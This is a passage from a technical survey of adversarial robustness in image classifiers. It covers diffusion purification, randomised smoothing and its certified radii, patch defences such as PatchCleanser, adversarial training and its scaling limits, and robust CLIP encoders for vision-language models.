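The budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. NADD is also quick, taking about one second per ImageNet image. Nguyen and colleagues call 44.2% a new record for both purification and adversarial training. They measured it with AutoAttack, which is weaker than PGD against purifiers, including NADD. On CIFAR-10, where they report both attacks, NADD scores 11.6 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, which puts it behind adversarial training.

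Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD with gradients they describe as exact, which was not done for most of its predecessors. But they used only 20 draws per gradient, which is too few, since Kassis and colleagues found that the noise levelled off at 64. The paper also gives no worst-of-N or majority-vote scores, so NADD's 59.5% should be compared with DiffPure's 46.8%, not with the 17.2% that DiffPure kept when the attacker could try more than once. Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work an attack designed to get around the noise and the pull towards the input.

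## Filters that come with a mathematical guarantee

Better attacks and stricter scoring lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy, and future attacks might lower it again. A certified defence avoids this problem for some test images by providing a proof, for each one, that no perturbation smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, can change the label. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. No perturbation smaller than r can push accuracy below that share.

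### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used method of this kind is randomised smoothing. It starts from any classifier f. To label an image x, the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this procedure, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. If f gives the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an l2 length below

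R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof for two classes runs as follows, for a picture that f labels "cat" in at least a share p of noisy copies:

1. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and moves by δ.
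2. The defender knows only that f labels at least a share p of the original cloud "cat". The worst f consistent with this has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels everything beyond it, in the direction of the shift, "dog". A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other f would lose more votes.
3. For this worst f, the share of "cat" votes after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
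4. That share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the "cat" vote from 99% to 63% at worst, so "cat" still wins. A perturbation of length 1.2 could lower it to 47%.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. If 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", p is at least about 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender can only conclude that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

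Certifying one ImageNet picture this way took Cohen and his co-authors 110 seconds. Labelling a picture without a certificate needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. The system gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote too close, so the guarantee protects against wrong labels but not missing answers.

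### A denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier

The theorem holds for every f, but the radius is useful only if f labels noisy pictures consistently. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy pictures, because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. When Salman, Sun and colleagues applied smoothing to a normally trained ResNet-50 in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), they could certify only 4% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

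They then left the classifier's weights alone and put a denoiser in front of it. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as a single function f, so the proof needs no change. They trained the denoiser to reproduce the clean picture and, in most versions, also to make the classifier label the denoised picture the same as the clean one. Certified accuracy rose to 33%. When they could not see a classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser using other networks instead, which gave 31%. This let them add certified defenses to the commercial image services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.

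The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the adversarial perturbation, and the attacker cannot influence that noise. Salman and colleagues describe this as turning adversarial defence into ordinary denoising, a problem researchers were already making steady progress on.

Diffusion models are the best-known product of that progress. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public ImageNet classifier without training either. They found the time t that corresponds to noise of size σ in the diffusion model, given by (1 − α)/α = σ², and used the model to estimate the clean picture in one step. Running the full chain of random updates gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because the model added details that sometimes belonged to another class.

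The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. "Specially trained" means the classifier was trained on noisy pictures, and "frozen" means its weights were left unchanged. Each figure uses the best noise level for its radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in a row.

| Defence | Classifier | l2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Specially trained | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
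| Best earlier results listed by Carlini and colleagues | Specially trained | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Salman and colleagues | Frozen | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | Frozen | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At radii of 0.5 and 1.0, the frozen classifier beat every specially trained one by a wide margin. This is the strongest evidence that a defender can protect an ordinary model without retraining it. Part of the margin arose because the frozen classifier was larger and had learned from more data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset but 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which is below the 60.4% of the best specially trained classifier without extra data. The advantage disappears at larger radii, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the filter inventing content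 when pictures are very noisy.

*DensePure* (2022) reports higher figures with the same diffusion model and classifier: 77.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 67.0% at 1.0. It denoises each noisy copy repeatedly and takes a vote, which multiplies the computation. Its rerun of the one-step method gave 74.0% and 59.8%, so some of the difference comes from the test rather than the method.

### Why better attacks do not lower these figures

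BPDA and EOT defeated earlier filters whose only evidence of robustness was that a search had found no adversarial example. The smoothing proof instead assumes the worst perturbation of each length and the worst classifier consistent with the vote, so knowing the weights, the denoiser or the noise level gives an attacker no further advantage. The proof also assumes fresh noise, so the attacker must not know the noise draws in advance.

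DiffPure has the same parts as the frozen pipeline of Carlini and his co-authors, and the smoothing theorem also applies to DiffPure if it takes a majority vote over many purified copies of a picture. Its noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ of about 0.17. If 99% of the copies get the right label, the theorem guarantees an l2 radius of about 0.39. The attacks that defeated DiffPure could change every pixel value by 8/255, an l2 length of up to 1.74, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem. DiffPure held up much better in Lee and Kim's test with an l2 budget of 0.5, which is closer to the guaranteed radius.

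A certificate is also useful when the picture may already have been attacked. If the attacker can move a picture by a distance of at most 0.5, and the system certifies a radius of 0.6 around the picture it receives, the original lies inside the certified region. The original must therefore get the same label. That label can still be wrong, but only if the system would also have mislabelled the original.

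### How little an l2 radius covers under a per-pixel budget

If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the perturbation has an l2 length of ε√d. An l2 radius R therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. The usual budget of 8/255 is far outside the certified radius in the example, especially for large pictures:

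| | CIFAR-10 | 224 × 224 colour picture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| l2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Change per value covered by R = 1.16, in brightness steps | 5.4 | 0.76 |
| Change per value covered by R = 0.5, in brightness steps | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| Smallest σ that could certify 8/255, if all 100,000 copies agree | 0.46 | 3.2 |

The 71.1% figure for ImageNet thus covers a change of a third of a brightness step across the whole picture, as well as larger changes to a few values, such as 8 steps in about 250 of them. To certify 8 steps everywhere, the defender would have to add noise more than three times as large as the range from black to white.

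Other kinds of noise offer little improvement. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that works for every classifier must have a standard deviation on the order of ε√d in nearly every pixel. They conclude that in large enough images, the noise will obscure the useful information.

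That conclusion is too strong for coarse features. Cohen and his co-authors point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, because a classifier can average over neighbouring pixels. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 picture reduces noise of 3.2 to 0.46 and leaves a 32 × 32 picture with the same noise that CIFAR-10 would need. Size alone is therefore not the obstacle, but the task is still very hard. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the frozen pipeline with σ = 0.5 had 32.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, and 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74.

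Kassis and colleagues left certified purifiers out of their attacks partly because, they argue, the guarantees cover only small l2 changes, while many changes beyond the certified radius are still invisible to people. Their smooth attack on DiffPure, for example, sets no limit on the change to each pixel, and no certificate of this kind addresses it.

### Recent work on accuracy and cost

Certification with a diffusion model is slow. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and his co-authors processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 processor, so the 100,000 copies for one picture took about two minutes. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 copies per picture and reported 1.5 seconds "per image" at a batch size of 32. One certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each copy.

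Some of the work since 2025 trains the classifier instead of keeping it frozen, to gain accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that certified accuracy improves significantly when the classifier is trained on the slightly unnatural pictures that a denoiser produces. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network to classify noisy pictures directly, which removes the separate denoiser and much of the computation it requires. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) keeps a pretrained classifier and guides the denoising over several steps, but it beat the one-step method in robust accuracy only at higher noise levels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between pictures, since some can tolerate more noise than others.

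*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to the image encoders of vision-language models. It certifies how far an attack can move an encoder's output, instead of certifying a label. The experiments used CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP with frozen weights, and 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

Other researchers try to reduce the number of copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough, with little loss. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 2.5σ, which mainly affects pictures for which the model gives nearly all copies the same answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims that its method certifies pictures nearly ten times faster.

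The methods that reduce computation the most also weaken the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with the original method takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. A calibration step then turns the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces most of the sampling with estimates that need less computation, and limits the error rate on average over pictures instead of for each one. Such average guarantees normally assume that new pictures resemble those used for calibration. An attacker can choose pictures that don't resemble them, so these methods are better suited to measuring a system's robustness on a test set than to checking pictures from strangers.

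### Patches and double masking

An attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign does not need to keep the change faint. A 32 × 32 patch covers only 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, but it can change the picture by an l2 distance of up to 55. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence against such patches. It assumes that the attacker controls one square region of at most a known size, which may be anywhere in the picture and contain anything.

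The defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks, placed so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 patch, six positions in each direction are enough if the masks are 64 × 64 pixels, which makes 36 masks. The system then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked pictures. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these labels agree, return that label.
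3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

The guarantee holds for every picture that, without the patch, the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks. For example, if a patch makes a picture of a dog look like a cat, the guarantee applies as long as the classifier labels the unpatched picture "dog" under every pair of masks.

In step 1, at least one mask hides the whole patch. This leaves the clean picture with one mask, which the classifier labels "dog", so the labels cannot all be "cat".

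In step 2, whichever mask is already in place, one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the label "dog", so again the labels cannot all be the same wrong answer.

The system can reach step 3 with "cat" as the most common label only if every other label failed the test. But the mask that hides the patch gives "dog", and adding any second mask still gives "dog", so the system would have returned "dog" in step 2.

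The proof holds whatever the patch contains, so an attacker cannot defeat it by optimising the patch against the defence. To certify a picture, the evaluator checks the model's predictions on the clean version under every pair of masks, which requires knowing the true label. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the defence will hold in use, but it does not certify an individual picture from outside the test set.

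Xiang and colleagues obtained about 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, compared with 84.8% without the defence. The best earlier certified defence reached 26.0% certified accuracy for a 2% patch. In the table, the masks always match the attack, and the last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.

| Attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square patch, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
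| One square patch, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square patch, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square patch, 64 × 64 pixels (8%) | 46.1% |
| One square patch, 112 × 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two square patches of 1% each | 45.8% |

The proof fails if the patch is even one pixel larger than the defender assumed. In the example, one mask covers columns 0 to 63 and the next covers columns 33 to 96. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at column 32 ends at column 64, so neither mask hides it completely. The one-pixel strip left visible may not be enough to fool the classifier, but nothing guarantees that it won't, and a much larger patch leaves much more visible. Overestimating the patch size is safer. When Xiang and his co-authors assumed a patch with four times the actual area, clean accuracy hardly changed, and certified accuracy fell gradually.

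Classifying a picture took about 0.67 seconds with 36 masks. Masks that miss the patch give labels that the attacker can control, so Xiang and his co-authors introduced a second round of masking to identify those labels. *CertMask* (2025) claims to need only one round and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. That would be a large improvement, but the claim needs independent checking. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to pictures with several labels, still ranked PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single labels.

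PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but it certifies few pictures if the classifier handles masked pictures poorly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested it on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures. Against patches made to fool the undefended networks, it slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other. After the researchers retrained the networks on masked pictures, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. A frozen ImageNet classifier tolerates masks well enough for PatchCleanser to protect it without retraining, but these traffic-sign networks had to be retrained first.

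## Training the classifier, its architecture or the filter against attacks

Training on masked pictures taught the traffic-sign networks to cope with masks. Adversarial training uses perturbed pictures in the same way. It has to generate new perturbations at every step, because the perturbations that fool a network depend on its weights, which change during training.

### One step of adversarial training

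Mądry and his co-authors wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each picture x, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender chooses the weights θ that keep the average of these worst losses low. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this formulation on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Apart from a refinement of the loss, one training step with their settings goes as follows:

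1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures.
2. Give each picture a random starting perturbation within the budget.
3. Run ten steps of PGD on every picture against the current weights, moving each value by 2/255 at a time.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights slightly to lower the loss, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

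Step 4 holds the worst perturbation fixed, even though new weights would have a different one. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this by showing that, at an exact maximum, the gradient computed this way equals the gradient of the worst loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the justification is approximate too. If the attack in step 3 is much too weak, the network learns to resist only that attack, as happened with thermometer encoding.

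### How the learned features and gradients change

In the earlier example with two measurements per picture, the most accurate classifier gave the coarse measurement a weight of 1 and the fine, non-robust one a weight of 40. If the attacker can move the pair by 0.25, the linear classifier that is most accurate under attack gives them weights of 1 and about 0.43. The fine measurement still contributes, but with about a ninetieth of its former weight. This classifier gets 85.2% of clean pictures right and 78.0% of attacked ones.

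In real networks, the change is visible in the gradient with respect to the image, which looks like noise for an ordinary network. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues observed in 2018 that an adversarially trained network's gradient follows edges and outlines that people also use to recognise the object. An attacker who follows such a gradient has to alter visible content. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which attacked pictures fooled people more easily when they were made using a robust network.

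### TRADES and its trade-off term

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy on clean pictures from stability under attack. It minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities. The second term only penalises the network for changing its answer and doesn't use the true label. β sets the size of the penalty.

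Suppose one network gives a cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" before an attack and 60% after it, while another gives 80% and 70%. With two classes, the first has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, and the second has 0.223 and 0.026. The total loss is the clean loss plus β times the divergence, so the first network has the lower total when β is below about 0.6. At β = 5, the value Bartoldson's team used, the totals are 1.24 and 0.35, so training favours the second.

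A larger β normally buys robustness with clean accuracy, but only up to a point. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with several values:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
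| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

When the setting is above 3, both columns fall, so there is no longer a trade-off between them. Earlier researchers found that 5 worked best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate this field, so the setting has to be tuned to the architecture.

### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The figures below come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026. They show accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where the ranking records one, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In a name such as WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic network.

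| Training | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| With extra unlabelled photographs, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| With 100 million generated pictures, 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| With 20 million better generated pictures, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
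| With 50 million better generated pictures, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, 300 million generated pictures | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The TRADES entry used a slightly smaller budget. The model in the last row still ranked first almost two years after its publication. Wu and colleagues reported higher accuracy, 95.8% on clean images and 75.0% under attack, but these are their own measurements, and the ranking does not include them.

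For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. In the copy of the ranking that Ecosyste.ms stored in February 2026, a transformer called Swin-L ranks first, with 78.6% clean and 59.7% robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same table has 76.5% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The ranking omits the much larger experiment in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), which trained a billion-weight network on a billion images and reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

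These rankings cannot show whether training beats filtering, because most of the filters in earlier sections are ineligible. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only defences that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when they classify a picture. This excludes JPEG compression, which lacks usable gradients, and DiffPure, which makes random choices. The rules exist because defences that break them often only make gradient attacks harder. The rules also make AutoAttack a fairly reliable test, so its figures for adversarial training deserve more trust than its figures for a randomised purifier.

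### Generated pictures

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more training images than accuracy does, and the results in the table are consistent with this. The robust accuracy of one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, rose from 59.5% to 67.3% as researchers switched from extra photographs to well-made generated images.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in each batch while keeping the network and the length of training the same. They measured robustness with 40 steps of PGD:

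| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

A network trained only on generated pictures did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of generated pictures and original photographs. The diffusion model that made the pictures had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so it added no new photographs. The improvement is still consistent with the theorem, which concerns what any method could extract from a given set of photographs. The experiment shows that adversarial training on the photographs alone extracted much less information than they contain. A transformer shown the same 50,000 photographs a thousand times tends to memorise them, and the generated pictures prevent this.

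### Scaling laws and the limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more of everything would go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. To the results they fitted the formula

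loss = A/Nᵖ + B · (1 + FID)^q / Dʳ + E · (1 + FID)ˢ,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second. Neither affects the third, which only better pictures can reduce, and even perfect ones leave E.

With good-quality images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43. With 100 times as much compute, the best network should therefore be about 13 times as large and trained on about 7 times as many images. Earlier record holders had used their compute less efficiently. Bartoldson's team followed the fitted rule and matched the previous best robustness with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for inference.

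The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by the paper's estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The paper's best network took a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth as much. Such a large extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method would change the formula's constants, but the result is still a persuasive reason not to expect scale alone to solve the problem.

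They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked pictures. In one example, a perturbation within the budget changed a picture of a horse so much that people no longer agreed it showed one. Such a picture is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, because the original content is gone, but the benchmark still counts the network's answer as an error. If the estimate is right, the best network on the ranking is about 16 points short of human performance, not 26.

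CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a change of 8/255 in every value can erase much of what a picture shows. Applying the 90% limit to larger photographs would require a new study.

### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson estimates that using ten PGD steps makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Training large networks for a long time multiplies that. Wu and colleagues' best network set the record on a dataset of thumbnails. At the speed they report, training it took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's processors, if each of the 10,000 passes covered 50,000 pictures.

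Researchers have tried to save computation by replacing the ten steps with a single one from a random start. On CIFAR-10, a small network that Wong and colleagues trained this way in 2020 reached 43.2% robust accuracy, close to the 44.0% of Mądry's larger one. The loss in accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 from Wong's team reached 26.2% and another team's ResNet-50 from the same year reached 35.0%.

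The loss of clean accuracy is harder to see, because papers on robust models seldom report the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table's third column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a related architecture. The fourth uses only exact matches, and the last compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary model of any kind. All gaps are averages in percentage points.

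| Data and budget | Models | Same or related architecture | Exact match only | Ten most robust, against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The exactly matched pairs give the best estimate of how much robust training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models have different architectures and often far more training data. But the estimate averages over several years of models, many now out of date. The current leading robust model on CIFAR-10 has 93.7% clean accuracy, only about a point below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the same ranking. That gap understates the loss from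 robust training, because the robust network is much larger and learned from 300 million additional images.

A defender can recover clean accuracy by running two networks. MixedNUTS, from 2024, combines the scores of an accurate network with those of a robust one. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, the best robust network alone has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. The stored copy at Ecosyste.ms lists MixedNUTS at 83.1% and 41.8%, a gain of about eight points in clean accuracy and a loss of less than one point in robust accuracy.

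### Attacks that the training did not include

A network learns to resist the perturbations that step 3 produces. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, a network trained against l-infinity attacks failed almost completely when the attacker slightly warped the picture.

Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on images altered by something other than an attack. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 pictures and tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network got 74.4% right and the robust ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which leaves little usable information for a network that relies mainly on coarse, high-contrast features. But adversarial training usually improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur. On the full set of corruptions, one robust network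 scored 82.8% and an ordinary one scored 73.5%.

Scaling up makes networks somewhat less vulnerable to new kinds of attack. Wang's billion-weight network was trained only against l-infinity attacks, but it beat earlier networks trained that way by about 14 points under l2 attacks and 13 under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes.

### Which design choices help

Architecture has contributed less than data on CIFAR-10. The ranking includes a redesigned WideResNet-70-16 with 71.1% robust accuracy, which is 0.4 points above the standard version. The transformers of Wu and colleagues seem at first to show a bigger effect, but their own figures separate the causes:

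| Network | Training passes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, as published in 2023 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/2, a third as many weights | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2, a larger version | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Most of the final gain came from training five times as long. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered even more. With the optimiser normally used to train WideResNets, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy.

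On ImageNet, small changes in design have made a larger difference. A standard vision transformer converts each patch of the picture with a single linear step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with a "convolutional stem", a few small overlapping convolutions. This change raised robustness to the attacks used in training, and helped even more against l1 and l2 attacks, which were not used in training. They also started training from strong pretrained weights and found that testing at a higher resolution helps.

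With these changes, ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network of a newer type, reached 49.5% robust accuracy. The older ResNet-50, which is about the same size, has 35.0%. Part of that gap comes from the training rather than the architecture.

Components added to an already robust network need the same suspicion as filters. MeanSparse, from 2024, flattens small variations in a network's internal signals around their average, on the theory that attackers exploit these variations. A flat stretch also gives PGD no gradient. AutoAttack credited MeanSparse with a gain in every case below, and an attack using BPDA removed it:

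| Robust network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

All three networks ended up slightly less robust than before. Bunzel still names the first of them as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on its AutoAttack score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a newer component. Combined with adversarial training, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.0 points against a set of standard attacks that included AutoAttack, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Given what happened with MeanSparse, a gain like this is more convincing once an independent team has attacked the component directly.

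### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan argued in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* that the right architecture could make a classifier robust without training it on attacks. Their classifier receives each image at several resolutions at once, with noise and small shifts added. It also combines predictions from several of its layers, using a rule that stops any one prediction from dominating. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Perturbations designed to make the classifier predict a particular class also looked like objects of that class, which seemed to confirm that it used robust features.

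Within months, Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and others found that the defence's randomness and combining rule masked its gradients. They used standard adaptive attacks to bring accuracy below 15% on both datasets, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that people can interpret, but the result shows that a network can have such gradients without being robust.

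### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences take a trained network and run an optimisation for each picture they receive. This may adjust the picture, the network's internal signals or some of its weights to improve a measure of consistency. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine such defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None clearly resisted attacks better than the fixed network it was built on, and several made that network less resistant while also slowing classification.

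SODEF, which had already failed with exact gradients in Lee and Kim's test, shows how this happens. Its designers added it to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 that has 66.6% robust accuracy by itself. Under AutoAttack, the combination had 71.3% robust accuracy. RobustBench now lists it at 64.2%, 2.4 points below the original network, after evaluators added attacks built on that network alone and transferred to the combination. These attacks ignored SODEF and did better than attacks that tried to follow gradients through it.

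### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model usually contains an image encoder, often CLIP, that turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A language model then takes the embedding and the user's question as input. Adversarial training of the whole system would take a lot of compute, so researchers retrain only the encoder.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, does this with labelled pictures. It perturbs each picture and trains the encoder to keep its embedding close to that of a text naming the right class. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, it solves

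min over φ of E[ max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

The new encoder must give every perturbed version of a picture nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean picture. The perturbations include "no change", so clean pictures also keep nearly their old embeddings. The language model can therefore use the new encoder without being retrained. TeCoA does not ensure this, because training on class names can discard details that the names do not mention.

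Schlarmann and colleagues reported that, at the small perturbation sizes they tested, swapping in the FARE encoder stopped attacks that had made a model output text of the attacker's choosing. A later method, SimCLIP, also trains without labels, by comparing the embeddings of clean and perturbed pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested all three encoders and found that perturbations built on ordinary CLIP transfer poorly to them, but perturbations built on one robust encoder transfer better to another. The encoders protect the step from picture to embedding, but they don't block an instruction written legibly in the picture, which a robust encoder should pass on faithfully.

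### Filters trained on attacks
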